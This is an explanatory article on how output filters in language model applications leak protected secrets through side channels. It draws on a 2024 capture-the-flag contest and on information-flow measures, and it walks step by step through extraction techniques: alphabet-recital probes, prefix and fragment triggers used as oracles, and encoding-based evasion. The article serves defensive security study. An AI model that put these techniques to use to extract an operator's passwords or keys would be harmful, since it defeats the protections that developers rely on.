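# How output filters that alter characters leak secrets in language model applications

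## Secrets, output filters and side channels in language model applications

A chatbot holds a password that contains the letter "b". A user asks which letter comes after "a", and the "b" is missing from the answer.

The chatbot is a language model application, a program built around a large language model, which produces text in response to text. Many such applications hold a secret, or protected string, which is the exact text that the application must not reveal, such as a password or a key. Often, an output filter inspects the model's reply and passes, changes or blocks it before the user sees it. The filter in this example deletes every character that occurs in the password, so a user who asks a harmless question about the alphabet can learn from the missing "b" that the password contains that letter.

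The example comes from a contest at a machine learning security conference in 2024. Teams built defences to protect a six-character secret, then tried to extract other teams' secrets. *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues, 2024) reports that one of the three winning attack teams asked what comes after "a" and watched which characters the filter replaced. Attackers broke each of the 44 accepted defences at least once.

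### The path of a message

The contest's rules are detailed enough to follow one message from end to end. Suppose the password is b7Kq2x.

The application puts its own instructions, called the system prompt, before the user's messages and normally hides them from the user. In the contest, the system prompt contained an instruction to be helpful, then the secret in a plain sentence, and finally up to 512 characters of instructions from the defending team. The application adds each user question to the conversation transcript and sends the whole transcript, including the system prompt, to the model. The secret is therefore part of the model's input every time it answers.

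The model replies, "The letter after a is b." This is correct and unrelated to the password. The application runs the reply through the output filter before showing it to the user. In the contest, the filter could be a short Python function, a second language model with its own instructions, or one after the other. The Python function received the conversation, the model's reply and the secret. It needs the secret to search for it, so the secret can also affect how the filter changes an unrelated sentence. If the function deletes every character that occurs in b7Kq2x, the user sees, "The letter after a is ." A filter that deletes, masks or replaces individual characters in this way is a character-altering filter.

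Commercial filters offer the same choice between passing, changing and blocking. AWS's *Remove PII from conversations by using sensitive information filters* describes a filter that Amazon's cloud business sells for personal data, passwords and access keys. For each type of data, the developer chooses whether the filter lets the text through and only reports the detection to the application, masks the item (a person's name becomes {NAME}), or blocks the whole reply and sends a message the developer wrote in advance. This filter recognises categories of data, whereas the contest's filters looked for one known string, but in both cases the user sees only the result.

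### Why developers add a filter

The easier option is to tell the model to keep the secret, but there is now extensive evidence that this works poorly. Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026), in *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, gave models a random 16-character code and told them never to reveal it. An AI agent, steered by a researcher, then tried to extract the code and succeeded with 296 of 363 models. A single disclosure counted as a success, so the figure doesn't measure how often each model leaks the code. The researchers had discarded 17 of the other 67 models and still listed 50 as pending, so not all of them can be counted as having kept the code.

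Filters look much better in the one direct comparison. Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, put three credentials in a system prompt and set an automated attacker on it, one that adapted its messages to the replies it received. Every defence that relied on instructions to the model broke within 300 rounds of ten attacks each. A filter that blocked any reply containing pieces of the system prompt let nothing through in 15,000 attacks. (The paper describes six runs of 5,000 attacks, which would make 30,000. It counted no leaks in any of them.)

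That zero should be read with caution because the scoring and the filter used much the same test. The scoring looked for the credentials, the chatbot's persona name and long runs of the system prompt as literal text, so almost by design, the filter would have stopped any reply that counted as a leak. The experiment does show that a fixed rule in ordinary code holds up where a model can be persuaded to break its rules, but it could not have detected information leaking in any other form. Most of the authors work for Swept AI, which sells testing of such defences.

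Official guidance is consistent with the experiment. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security advice for software developers, recommends an independent check on the output over instructions in the system prompt in *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*. It also warns developers not to keep credentials in the system prompt. Anthropic's *Reduce prompt leak*, written for developers who use its Claude models, suggests searching replies for keywords that might indicate a leak, and adds that no method is foolproof.

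### Disclosure, evasion and side channels

People often run together three quite different ways of losing a secret.

The simplest kind of leak is direct disclosure, in which the model states the secret and the user reads it. Serpa and colleagues counted leaks of this kind. A filter that searches for the exact string stops them.

In filter evasion, the model states the secret in a form that the filter does not recognise. A text search looks for particular characters in a particular order, but the secret can be written in other ways, such as in an encoding or with something between the letters. Deep and colleagues acknowledge that their filter would miss these. The contest organisers concluded that attackers are likely to evade filters even in the easiest case for the defender, who knows exactly which short string to look for. When evasion succeeds, the filter passes the reply as harmless and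 makes no visible change.

A side channel leaks information through a system's behaviour rather than through the content it was meant to deliver. In the alphabet example, the model never outputs the password, but the user learns about it from how the filter changed an unrelated sentence. The user already knows what comes after "a" and asks only to see how the system reacts, which makes the question a probe. The filter serves as an oracle, the security term for any part of a system whose visible reaction reveals the answer to a question about the secret, often only yes or no. Here the question is whether the password contains a "b".

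Distinguishing evasion of a filter from leakage through its alterations matters in practice because fixing the first can worsen the second. A developer would naturally respond to evasion by making the filter match more loosely, so that it also catches partial and disguised copies of the secret. But a looser filter also alters more ordinary text, and an attacker can observe each alteration. A developer who tests the application by searching the visible replies for the password will catch direct disclosure and perhaps some evasion, but will miss the leak in "The letter after a is .", because that reply contains even less of the password than the model's original reply did.

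An attacker can also combine the methods. Some contest teams extracted a likely secret by evasion, then used the defence to check it without using one of their limited official guesses. This worked because certain defences responded differently when the output contained the true secret. Information can also leak through signals other than a filter's response. Deep and colleagues observed leaks through changes in the model's refusals, and *LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs* (2026) examines what an attacker can infer from the text that remains after a filter has removed direct and near copies of the secret. The discussion from here on covers side channels, both through the filter and around it.

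### What the attacker sees and knows

The attacker is a patient but ordinary user who can send many messages, ask about anything, start fresh conversations and compare the replies. Contest participants held 137,063 chats with the 44 defences, and Deep and colleagues' automated attacker sent 5,000 messages in a full-length campaign. At that scale, a filter that leaks very little per reply may still leak the whole secret.

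The attacker sees only the final text, while the system prompt, the model's unfiltered reply and the application's logs stay with the operator. The contest enforced this separation, giving only defenders a debugging view that showed each step of their own filter. Real applications have to enforce it too, which is easy to get wrong. For example, the diagnostic output of AWS's filter contains the original value that the filter masked, so an application that forwarded this output to its users would disclose the data.

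The attacker may also know the filter's rule or guess it. Researchers usually assume this, and *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues, 2023) does so for most of its attacks. The assumption helps separate privacy that a system really provides from "privacy-through-obscurity", which lasts only until someone learns the configuration. Many components also come in a few standard versions, so an attacker may be able to guess which one is in use. Some of the paper's attacks worked without this knowledge, including one on GitHub Copilot, a commercial coding assistant whose filter the researchers could not inspect.

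Later experience supports them. According to the organisers of the 2024 contest, the most successful attackers had worked out exactly how the defences operated, including the filters. Later that year, users discovered that ChatGPT cut off conversations in which certain personal names came up, as it had done with at least one name since 2023. OpenAI had not published the names, but users on Reddit and social media compiled a list from the error messages, and Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) printed the five that were still blocked. OWASP likewise says that even if an application's instructions are hidden, people who use it and watch its replies will almost certainly work out many of its restrictions.

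A filter's rule is hard to keep secret because the filter reveals it by acting, and the attacker chooses when it acts. Hiding the rule helps somewhat, since the attacker has to send messages to work it out, and the operator can limit or notice those messages. But the attacker only has to work it out once, because the rule usually stays the same for months and for every user.

Open design, an old computer security principle named by Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder, holds that protection mechanisms "should not depend on the ignorance of potential attackers" (quoted by the security blog Shostack + Friends, 2005). They should depend on keys or passwords, which are easier to protect. An output filter meets this standard if it still protects the password when the attacker has its full source code with only the password blanked out. The character-deleting filter fails, because anyone who reads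 the code knows what a missing letter means.

### The padding oracle

Cryptographers had met the same problem two decades earlier. In 2002 Serge Vaudenay's *Security Flaws Induced by CBC Padding* showed that error messages could let an attacker decrypt text without the key. The encryption method he studied cuts a message into blocks, typically of eight bytes, and fills up the last block with padding in a fixed pattern, such as one byte with the value 1 or two bytes with the value 2. The receiver decrypts the message, checks the pattern and, in many systems, reports an error if it is wrong. An attacker who has intercepted an encrypted block can put a block of their own in front of it and send both to the receiver. The receiver combines the front block with the decrypted contents of the one behind it, so changing the last byte of the front block changes the last decrypted byte in a predictable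 way. The attacker tries one value after another until the error stops, learning from each response only whether the padding was valid. The last byte has then most likely come out as 1, and simple arithmetic gives the original byte. With 256 possible values this takes 128 attempts on average, and a whole block of eight bytes takes about 1,024. Some protocols were partly protected because they ended the session at the first error. According to Wikipedia's *Padding oracle attack*, a fix for a related attack in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, was found in 2016 to have introduced another flaw of this kind, known as a padding oracle.

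### A definition for machine learning systems

Debenedetti and colleagues (2023) cite attacks on error messages as the model for their work. They define a privacy side channel as any case in which an attacker can probe the components around a machine learning model and learn significantly more about its training data, or about other users' queries, than a similarly capable attacker could learn from the model alone. These components include training data filters, input preprocessing, output filters, and filters that reject suspicious queries. The attacker only needs to send queries and read the responses, without taking physical measurements such as power consumption. Information leaks because a component treats one piece of text differently depending on other, private text. In one experiment, a filter meant to stop a model from reciting its training data made it possible to extract private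 keys from that data.

A password in a system prompt is neither training data nor another user's query, so the definition does not quite cover it. The 2024 contest report, which shares some authors with the earlier paper, extends the definition by describing the contest's leaking filters as similar side channels. The comparison with "the model alone" also needs adjusting, because many models will state the password outright under pressure, as the count by Serpa and colleagues indicates. An application with a leaky filter may well reveal less than the same application with no filter. It is more useful to compare the same reply before and after filtering. "The letter after a is b" reveals something about the password only once the filter has left a gap in it. By that measure the filter is the source of the leak, even if it has also prevented worse ones.

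## How replacing single characters reveals a secret

The 2024 contest was a capture-the-flag competition, a security contest in which players try to obtain a hidden string called the flag. It was held at SaTML, the IEEE's conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. The flag was the six-character secret, and each character was a lowercase letter, a capital letter or a digit. Khomsky, Maloyan and Nutfullin (2024), who took part, report in *Prompt Injection Attacks in Defended Systems* that each defence and model had its own random secret.

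### The competition

Teams could defend two models from 2023, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2. The organisers tested whether each defended chatbot could still answer ordinary questions, because a chatbot that refuses everything reveals no secret but is useless. Thirty-nine teams submitted 72 defences, and 44 of the defences passed.

The attack phase had two overlapping stages. In the first, attackers could question any defence as often as they liked, but it held a random practice secret. In the second, the secret was fixed. Attackers had ten guesses per defence, and a successful team scored 1,050 points minus 50 for each chat it had opened, before bonuses and adjustments for difficulty. A team could therefore work out a filter's rule in the first stage without losing points, then use the second stage only to apply it.

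Attackers eventually broke every defence, but they rarely succeeded in any single chat. Debenedetti and colleagues report that teams found the secret in 5,461 of the 137,063 chats, or 4%, and that 35 of the 65 attacking teams found at least one. The attacks were less varied than the number of chats suggests, since only 40,878 of the opening messages were distinct. Repossi (2024), in *SaTML 2024 LLM CTF Write-up*, counted 11 breaches in 73 attempts on a defence that finished 14th of 24.

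### The evidence for the leak

The contest report describes the leak in a short appendix passage about Shrug Face, a winning attack team. The passage does not identify the defences whose filters replaced single characters, or give the number of secrets leaked this way. The two sample filters included as code in the report both check for the whole secret or a near copy of it, so neither would alter an answer about the alphabet.

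The organisers published all the chats, which could supply part of the missing count. According to the data card by Debenedetti and colleagues, each record holds the secret, the team's guesses, and every reply before and after filtering. A researcher could read the 44 defences, pick out the filters that alter single characters, and count the ordinary replies they changed. That would show how many times information leaked.

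The contest showed that this leak occurred, but its dataset does not show how many secrets teams extracted this way. The dataset labels a chat as successful if a team submitted a correct guess with it, and does not record how the team arrived at the guess. If a team collected characters over several chats, only the last chat carries the label. The organisers checked a sample and found such cases rare, but a team that first found the characters and then worked out their order would produce this pattern.

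### A worked example

Defenders had a good reason to filter single characters, because such a filter catches a secret's characters however the model spaces or orders them. Repossi's Python filter instead deleted the whole secret and six versions of it with a full stop, hyphen, space, slash, semicolon or colon between the characters, so a secret with any other separator would pass.

Here is such a filter in pseudocode. It puts an asterisk where the earlier filter left a gap, which makes the results easier to read.

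```
filter(reply, secret):
    for each character c in reply:
        if c occurs anywhere in secret:
            replace c with *
    return reply
```

The password is again b7Kq2x. Suppose the user asks for one-character answers and the model always answers correctly.

| Question | Correct answer | Answer shown | What the user learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which letter comes after a? | b | * | The password contains b |
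| Which letter comes after b? | c | c | It does not contain c |
| Which letter comes after p? | q | * | It contains q |
| Which letter comes after w? | x | * | It contains x |
| Which letter comes after j? | k | k | It does not contain lowercase k |
| Which capital letter comes after J? | K | * | It contains capital K |
| Which digit comes after 1? | 2 | * | It contains 2 |
| Which digit comes after 6? | 7 | * | It contains 7 |

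The user now has six characters. If the password is known to have six, as in the contest, the user can stop.

The table needs few questions because they happen to ask about characters in the password. A user who tested the 62 possible characters one at a time in random order would find the last of the password's six characters, on average, at the 54th question. Replies in full sentences speed up the search because every character in them passes through the same filter. When the user sees "The letter after a is *.", the asterisk shows that the password contains "b", and the rest of the sentence rules out T, h, e, l, t, r, a, f, i and s. Of the 62⁶ (about 56.8 billion) possible passwords, a bare asterisk in answer to the first question leaves 5.3 billion, while the full sentence leaves 2.2 billion.

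The fastest way is to ask the model to write out the lowercase letters, the capitals and the digits. The filter then returns this:

```
a*cdefghijklmnop*rstuvw*yz
ABCDEFGHIJ*LMNOPQRSTUVWXYZ
01*3456*89
```

One reply reveals everything that the table did and gives the same information about all the other characters, so limiting the number of messages does little to prevent this leak. The contest imposed such a limit by charging 50 points per chat, but an attacker could have obtained the full set of characters in one chat.

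### Why neighbouring letters work

To notice that a filter has changed a reply, the user has to know what the reply said before, and in most conversations they don't. If a chatbot recommends a restaurant and the name arrives with a character missing, the user may not be able to tell which character it was. If the user asks for the alphabet, however, they know what the model must have written and can compare it with what appears on the screen. Any other text the user knows by heart would work, but the alphabet is short and covers every letter.

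The question also never mentions the secret, which helps it get past the many defences that look for suspicious requests. The Python filter that Khomsky and colleagues entered in the contest refused to answer any message containing "secret" or one of 20 other spellings, most of them translations. A question about the alphabet contains none of these. The model also has no reason to refuse the question, since it is harmless and its correct answer would be the same if there were no password.

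The method fits poorly into the usual catalogues of attacks. Most of these concern prompt injection, in which text from a user or another outside source leads a model to depart from the developer's instructions. *SoK* (2026), a taxonomy of prompt injection, categorizes the winning contest strategies but leaves out the probing of filters as oracles, which it treats as a method of search. This omission is reasonable, because a user who asks about the alphabet isn't trying to override any instruction. But a developer who tests an application only against known injections will miss this leak.

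### The set of characters and their order

The neighbour questions reveal which characters the password contains, but not their order. The filter checks only whether a character occurs anywhere in the password, so b7Kq2x and x2qK7b produce the same visible text for any given model reply.

The number of possible strings left depends on whether any character repeats. Six different characters can be arranged in 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 720 ways. If testing all 62 characters turns up only five, one of them occurs twice, and the filter does not show which. Any of the five could be the repeated character, with 360 arrangements for each, so the attacker has 1,800 strings left to try instead of 720.

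| Distinct characters in the secret | Share of random six-character secrets | Strings left once the set is known |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 77.9% | 720 |
| 5 | 20.5% | 1,800 |
| 4 | 1.5% | 1,560 |
| 3 or fewer | under 0.1% | at most 540 |

In the most common case, the filter reduces the number of candidates from 56.8 billion to 720. Security researchers measure such a reduction in bits, where one bit of leakage halves the number of equally likely candidates. A random six-character secret holds about 36 bits, and knowing its set of characters reveals 26 of them.

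How well the remaining 9.5 bits protect the password depends on how many guesses the attacker can make. At one guess per second, trying all 56.8 billion possible passwords would take about 1,800 years, while trying the remaining 720 takes 12 minutes. A login page that locks after ten attempts would still keep out nearly all attackers, since ten guesses among 720 succeed 1.4% of the time. The contest also allowed ten guesses per defence, so knowing only the set of characters would rarely have won the points.

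The attacker still has to find the order of the characters another way. Shrug Face found that it sometimes helped to request one or two characters at a time instead of the whole secret. Some teams checked their candidates against the defence's responses, a method covered later with the yes-or-no leaks. Knowing which characters the secret contains makes finding the order easier. It also exposes decoys, the false secrets that many contest defences planted to mislead attackers. If a chatbot gives "J8Xe4g" as its password but the user has already seen an intact "e" in another reply, the password is a decoy.

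Passwords chosen by people are easier to guess than random ones. Suppose the filter reveals the letters a, e, l, p, s and t. These can be arranged in 720 ways, but if the password is an English word, the attacker can start with pastel, petals, plates, pleats, staple and palest.

Long random keys are much safer. The code that Serpa and colleagues hid in their system prompts, HpwxuMA9wI3oSeqP, has 16 characters, 15 of them distinct. Their experiment involved no filter of this kind, but if one had revealed the set of characters, about 157 trillion strings would have remained. The filter would have leaked a great deal of information, but still left too many strings to guess. This is a good reason to use long keys, but it doesn't justify keeping the filter, because an attacker may be able to combine the set with information from another source.

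### When the model makes mistakes

The example assumed that the model always gets the alphabet right. In practice, models make mistakes, and the user sees only the filtered output.

If the model wrongly answers "d" to the question about "a", and the password contains no "d", the user sees the wrong letter unchanged. The user learns nothing about "b", but the mistake is obvious and they can ask again. A wrong answer is misleading when it occurs in the password. If the model answers "q", the filter hides it, and the user concludes that the password contains "b". This is true of b7Kq2x but could be false for another password.

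Such false readings should be rare. Suppose the model gets one question in a hundred wrong and its wrong answers are spread evenly over the characters. About one in ten wrong answers would be a character of the password, so roughly one question in a thousand would give a false reading. Real mistakes are unlikely to be spread so evenly, and a model may repeat the same one, so it helps to vary the question. For example, also asking for the letter before "c" gives a second reading of "b".

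In tests, models very rarely get neighbour questions wrong. *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) describes a check in which three OpenAI models had to name the letter after each letter of the ordinary alphabet. All three got every one right, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were also perfect on the preceding letter. The prompts included the alphabet, which made the task easier than it would be from memory, but an attacker can include it too. *Can Large Language Models generalize analogy solving like children can?* (2024) reports a similar test in which all the models did better on the adjacent letter than on the letter two places away, so an attacker can expect more reliable answers when asking about adjacent letters.

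Other questions about characters get much noisier answers. Language models process text as tokens, which often span several characters, so they don't have direct access to spelling. *SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models whose parameters anyone can download. Several were almost perfect at deciding whether a string contains a given letter. But when the models counted the characters in English words without worked examples or extended reasoning, accuracy fell from 97.7% for words of one token to 46.2% for words of six or more. Given the positions of the first and last characters of a passage in a long text, the best model copied the passage correctly only 6.75% of the time. An attacker would need many repetitions to get reliable answers about counts or positions, but needs very few when asking about neighbours.

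Better models won't stop this leak. A stronger model may be harder to persuade to state the password, but it will recite the alphabet at least as accurately, and the filter will replace the same characters.

### The filter's copy of the secret

In the contest, the model always had the secret in its system prompt, but the worked example doesn't depend on this. If the developer deleted the password from the system prompt and left it in the filter, every row of the table would be the same. The model would still answer "b" because "b" follows "a", and the filter would still replace the "b" because its copy of the password contains one.

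Instructions to the model therefore do not prevent this leak. Serpa and colleagues told their models not to confirm or deny guesses about the code. A model could follow that instruction while a filter that alters characters revealed the code's characters one by one. Training a model to put the developer's instructions ahead of the user's would not help either, because a question about the alphabet does not conflict with the developer's instructions.

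The leak also limits what a developer gains by following OWASP's advice to keep credentials out of the system prompt. The advice is sound, because a model cannot state a password it has never received. But a cautious developer might keep the filter in case the password reaches the model some other way, such as through a document that the chatbot retrieves. The filter would then be the only part of the application that still held the password and visibly reacted to it, so removing the filter would make the password safer.

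### Damage and leakage

When this filter puts an asterisk in an ordinary reply, it damages the answer for an honest user and reveals a character of the password to an attacker. For example, a puzzled customer who posts a screenshot of a chatbot that cannot write the letter "b" has published part of the password. A developer therefore cannot justify the spoiled text as a trade-off for security.

A reply that arrives unaltered also leaks information, though more slowly, because it shows that none of its characters are in the password. The filter would be guaranteed to leak nothing only if it treated the reply the same way whatever the password was.

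The link between damage and leakage holds for each reply, but a low overall rate of damage does not mean that the secret is safe. About 96% of random six-character secrets contain at least one lowercase letter, so filtering nearly any of them will eventually alter English prose. How soon depends on the letter. Roughly one letter in eight in English text is an "e", so filtering a password that contains "e" would damage almost every sentence, and the developer would notice at once. A filter for b7Kq2x might leave many replies untouched and seem to work well, because its characters are all fairly uncommon, but an attacker can prompt a "q" by asking which letter comes after "p".

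The contest's own test of usefulness had this weakness. Attackers faced only defences that had passed it, so the filters that leaked characters must have passed. The test included parts of MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions whose options are usually labelled A to D. About two thirds of random six-character secrets contain none of those four capitals. With such a secret, a character-altering filter could leave every one-letter answer intact and still expose all six characters by altering them in a recited alphabet.

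## How the matching rule and the replacement change what leaks

The developer of an output filter chooses a trigger, which is the text the filter reacts to, and an action, which is what the filter then does. In the worked example, the trigger was any single character of the password, and the action was to replace it with an asterisk. The trigger determines which questions about the secret an attacker can get answered, while the action determines how clearly the output reveals the answers and whether it reveals anything else.

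### Which text sets off the filter

The table compares five triggers for the password b7Kq2x, from strictest to loosest. In each test, the attacker gets a single candidate string into a reply and sees whether the filter reacts. The attacker knows the trigger and that the password has six characters, each a letter or a digit.

| Trigger | Strings that set it off | Most tests needed | What the attacker then has |
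|---|---|---|---|
| The whole secret | b7Kq2x | 56.8 billion | The secret |
| The secret with one character missing | 7Kq2x, bKq2x, b7q2x, b7K2x, b7Kqx, b7Kq2 | 916 million | Five of the six characters, in order |
| Any three neighbouring characters | b7K, 7Kq, Kq2, q2x | 238,328 | The secret |
| The beginning, however short | b, b7, b7K and so on | 372 | The secret |
| Any single character | b, 7, K, q, 2, x | 62 | The set of characters, without their order |

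A filter that requires an exact match on the whole secret can only confirm complete guesses. It is nearly useless for finding candidates but very good for checking them, which is how some contest teams used it. If an attacker has already narrowed the password to 720 candidates by other means, all 720 fit into a reply of about 5,000 characters, and the filter will alter only the correct one.

A trigger that tolerates one missing character reacts to six of the 916 million possible five-character strings. An attacker testing strings at random would find one of them after about 131 million tests on average, compared with 28 billion for the exact match. That string's missing character could be any of 62 in any of six places, which leaves 367 different candidates for the whole password.

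Triggering on the beginning of the secret is much worse than requiring an exact match. A developer might use this rule in an application that displays text as the model produces it, because the filter has to act before the whole secret has appeared. Suppose the filter masks as much of the beginning as it finds, replacing each character with an asterisk. The attacker tries single characters until "b" comes back as an asterisk. Then "ba" comes back as "\*a", "bb" as "\*b", and eventually "b7" as two asterisks. Each position takes at most 62 tests, so six positions take at most 6 × 62 = 372. With an exact match, the attacker has to get all six characters right at once, from 62⁶ possibilities.

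An attacker can run many tests with one message, because a reply of 10,000 characters contains nearly 10,000 overlapping five-character strings. If the model copied the strings without mistakes, about 92,000 such replies would cover all 916 million, and the contest's attackers opened more chats than that.

Fragment triggers also remove the protection of a long key. An attacker cannot realistically find a random 16-character key by testing guesses against an exact-match filter. But if the filter reacts to any three neighbouring characters of the key, the same 238,328 tests find all 14 fragments, and the overlaps between them will usually show their order. A model can behave this way without a filter. Serpa and colleagues observed one that withheld list items containing a three-character fragment of the secret. The filter that stopped every counted leak in Deep and colleagues' experiment also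 reacted to pieces of the protected text. How much such a filter leaks depends mainly on how short the pieces are.

### Why catching more variants can reveal more

A developer who learns that attackers disguise the secret will want the filter to catch the disguised versions. Whether catching them creates a new leak depends on whether they still contain the whole secret.

Repossi's filter caught the secret with any of six separators between its characters. The filter from the team WreckTheLine caught it in three standard encodings (base64, base32 and hexadecimal). An attacker must already have all six characters of the secret in the right order to set off either filter, so these extra checks block some evasion and leak almost nothing about the secret.

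Ignoring capitals also helps the attacker, who can now test only lowercase strings. This cuts the number of candidates from 56.8 billion to 2.2 billion. A match doesn't reveal which letters are capitals, but b7Kq2x has four letters and so only 16 possible capitalisations.

A filter leaks the most when it also catches incomplete copies, because the attacker can then test part of the secret without knowing the rest. Hestia, another of the three winning defence teams, used such a filter. Debenedetti and colleagues describe it as a sliding window that checked the reply for anything matching the secret, ignoring capitals and allowing one missing character. The published code of one Hestia filter also ignores capitals, but it allows only the first or last character to be missing, so for our password it would look for 7Kq2x and b7Kq2. It is looser than the description in allowing up to two other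 characters between each character and the next.

An attacker who also ignores capitals has about 60 million five-character strings to test, and two of them match. Gaps shorten the search further. Because the filter may skip characters, each starting point in a text covers up to 50 different five-character strings instead of one, so one reply can test up to 50 times as many candidates. Skipping characters also lets the filter catch a secret that the model has padded with punctuation.

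The same code joins the user's latest message to the model's reply before searching. If a filter does this and visibly reacts to a match, users can test a guess by typing it, without persuading the model to write anything.

Hestia's filter included a partial remedy: it searched for three decoys as well as the secret, so a reaction showed only that the attacker had hit one of four strings. WreckTheLine's filter likewise reacted to its five decoys. Decoys help only while the attacker cannot tell them from the secret. Both teams' decoys were fixed, and attackers could collect them during the practice stage.

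### What the filter does to a match

Deleting a character reveals as much as masking it when the user already knows the text, as with the alphabet. The choice between the two matters for unfamiliar text, especially when the model states the secret.

The next table applies six actions to two replies. The trigger is again any single character of b7Kq2x.

| Action | "The letter after a is b." | "The password is b7Kq2x." |
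|---|---|---|
| Deletion | The letter after a is . | The password is . |
| One fixed marker for each altered stretch | The letter after a is [REDACTED]. | The password is [REDACTED]. |
| One asterisk per character | The letter after a is *. | The password is \*\*\*\*\*\*. |
| Fixed substitution | The letter after a is m. | The password is m4Df9g. |
| Random substitution | The letter after a is r. | The password is T0vj8c. |
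| Deletion, then repair by a second model | The letter after a is b. | The password is unavailable. |

Deletion is the hardest change to notice in unfamiliar text and doesn't show how much is missing. It also joins the text on either side of the match. If a reply contains one copy of the secret inside another, deleting the inner copy joins the two parts of the outer one. Repossi's filter searched only once for each form of the secret, so it would have let the rejoined copy through. A fixed marker keeps the parts separate, and it hides the secret's length as long as the filter replaces the whole stretch with a single marker.

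A filter that writes one mask symbol per character reveals the secret's length. GitLab's *Identify masked variable output clearly* describes a case on its software development platform, where one part of the system replaced secret values in logs with [MASKED] and another replaced them with a row of x's. The proposed change put [MASKED] over the first eight x's but kept the total length, so a twelve-character value would appear as [MASKED]xxxx. Knowing the length of a long random key helps an attacker very little. For a 16-character key, for example, all the shorter possible strings together number less than 2% of the 16-character ones. Length matters more for short secrets, because an attacker can use it to pick out the ones worth attacking.

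Fixed substitution is the worst of the six. If the filter always turns "b" into "m", a user who asks for the alphabet sees "m" where "b" should be. A full list of letters and digits reveals every substitution. When the model states the password, the user can then translate m4Df9g back into b7Kq2x. Asterisks would have hidden the order of the characters.

Random substitution prevents this translation because the replacement changes each time. But a user who gets the same sentence twice can compare the copies to find where the filter acted, since any character that differs was probably replaced. This is less reliable if the model also changes its wording. If the model prints the alphabet, one copy is enough because the user already knows what each letter should be.

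WreckTheLine's filter sent the user's own message back in place of the reply if it found the secret or a decoy. The echo reveals nothing about the secret that the user hadn't already typed, but a chatbot rarely repeats a question word for word, so the filter's reaction is unmistakable. Hestia's filter could return an empty reply and end the session, which is just as obvious but forces the attacker to open a new chat each time.

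### Changes that do not depend on the secret

Some contest filters altered nearly every reply, but the changes leaked nothing about the password. RSLLM, the remaining winning defence team, converted everything Llama 2 wrote to lowercase. This rule does not depend on the password, so the reply "The letter after a is b." becomes "the letter after a is b." whether the password is b7Kq2x or anything else.

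Lowercasing the output gives the secret some protection. If Llama 2 stated the password, the user would see b7kq2x and have ten guesses to find the right one of 16 possible capitalisations. A random six-character secret has about five letters on average, which gives 32 capitalisations. Attackers evaded this protection by getting models to describe each character's case in words. RSLLM's filter also removed the secret and common variations of it, a separate step that depended on the secret. Lowercasing leaks nothing by itself, but it can't stop another step in the same filter from leaking.

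For GPT-3.5, RSLLM randomised the capitals and had a second model restore them. This relies on a model being able to work out where capitals belong in ordinary prose, but not in a random string such as a password. The team also tried changing random letters in long words and having the second model repair the spelling, but abandoned this because the repaired text sometimes contained errors. Hestia used a second model for capitals too, and gave it no other task because the model made unwanted edits when its instructions were more complex.

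A developer could try the same kind of repair to hide the gaps left by a character-altering filter. It would work best on predictable text, which is also what an attacker asks for. For example, a second model could easily restore the "b" in "The letter after a is ." without having seen the password. But its mistakes would tend to occur where the filter had removed something, so an attacker could still find the affected letters by repeating the question, though more slowly. The second model should not receive the secret. Repossi included the secret in the second model's instructions so that the model could remove it, which created another place it could leak from.

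### Measuring the leak in bits

The leaks described so far range from ruling out one guess in billions to listing every character of a password. Researchers in quantitative information flow, the study of how much a program's output reveals about its secret input, have ways to measure these leaks on one scale.

The visible reply can be written as a function of the secret and the query:

```
visible reply = f(secret, query)
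```

This assumes that the model and the filter always respond to the same query in the same way. For each query, the function then sorts all possible secrets into groups that produce the same visible reply. The attacker learns only which group the secret belongs to. Asking which letter comes after "a" splits the possible passwords into 5.3 billion that contain "b" and 51.5 billion that do not.

Mutual information is the average number of bits by which seeing the reply reduces the attacker's uncertainty. An asterisk in answer to this question provides 3.4 bits but appears for only 9% of passwords, and a visible "b" provides 0.14 bits, so the average is 0.45 bits. A yes-or-no question can provide at most one bit on average, and only when it splits the candidates in half. Testing a single complete password against an exact-match filter provides less than a billionth of a bit, because it separates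 one candidate from all the others. Loosening the trigger usually makes the split more even, so the attacker learns more from each test.

*On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* (Smith, 2009) shows that an average can hide a serious risk. Suppose a secret is 64 random bits. One program prints the entire secret if its last three bits are zero (one secret in eight) and otherwise prints the number 1. Another program always prints the last nine bits. Measured by mutual information, the second program leaks more, 9 bits against 8.2. Yet an attacker can correctly guess the whole secret at least one time in eight from the first program's output, but only one time in 2⁵⁵ from the second's.

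Smith's alternative, min-entropy leakage, measures how much the output improves the attacker's chance of guessing the secret in one try:

```
leakage = log2( chance of a correct guess after seeing the reply
                / chance of a correct guess before )
```

By this measure, the first program leaks about 61 bits. If a program is deterministic and all secrets are equally likely, the leakage is the logarithm of the number of possible outputs. The full recital of letters and digits has 68.5 million possible outputs, one for each set of up to six characters, so it leaks 26 bits, as before. The average chance of guessing the password in one try rises from one in 56.8 billion to one in 829.

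Mutual information helps estimate how quickly an attacker will make progress over many messages. Min-entropy leakage better reflects the risk when a single correct guess is enough to do damage.

Neither number for a single message is enough to predict how much a series of messages will leak, so a developer who wants to know what a filter leaks has to consider the whole series that an attacker can send. Smith points out that testing one password and asking whether the secret is larger than some number both have a min-entropy leakage of one bit. But 36 password tests divide the possible secrets into at most 37 groups, while 36 well-chosen comparisons can divide them into 2³⁶ (68.7 billion), which is more than the number of possible passwords.

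### The fewest answers an attacker needs

Boreale (2014), in *On formally bounding information leakage in deterministic programs*, states that min-entropy leakage cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of distinct observations. A deterministic filter with k distinguishable reactions can therefore leak at most log₂(k) bits per query, and at most N log₂(k) bits over N queries.

A random six-character password holds 35.7 bits. If the filter gives only yes-or-no answers, 35 answers can distinguish at most 34.4 billion passwords, which is too few. To be certain of the password, an attacker needs at least 36 answers in the worst case, whatever the questions. Most triggers in the first table require far more, because the attacker can't use them to ask questions that split the candidates in half.

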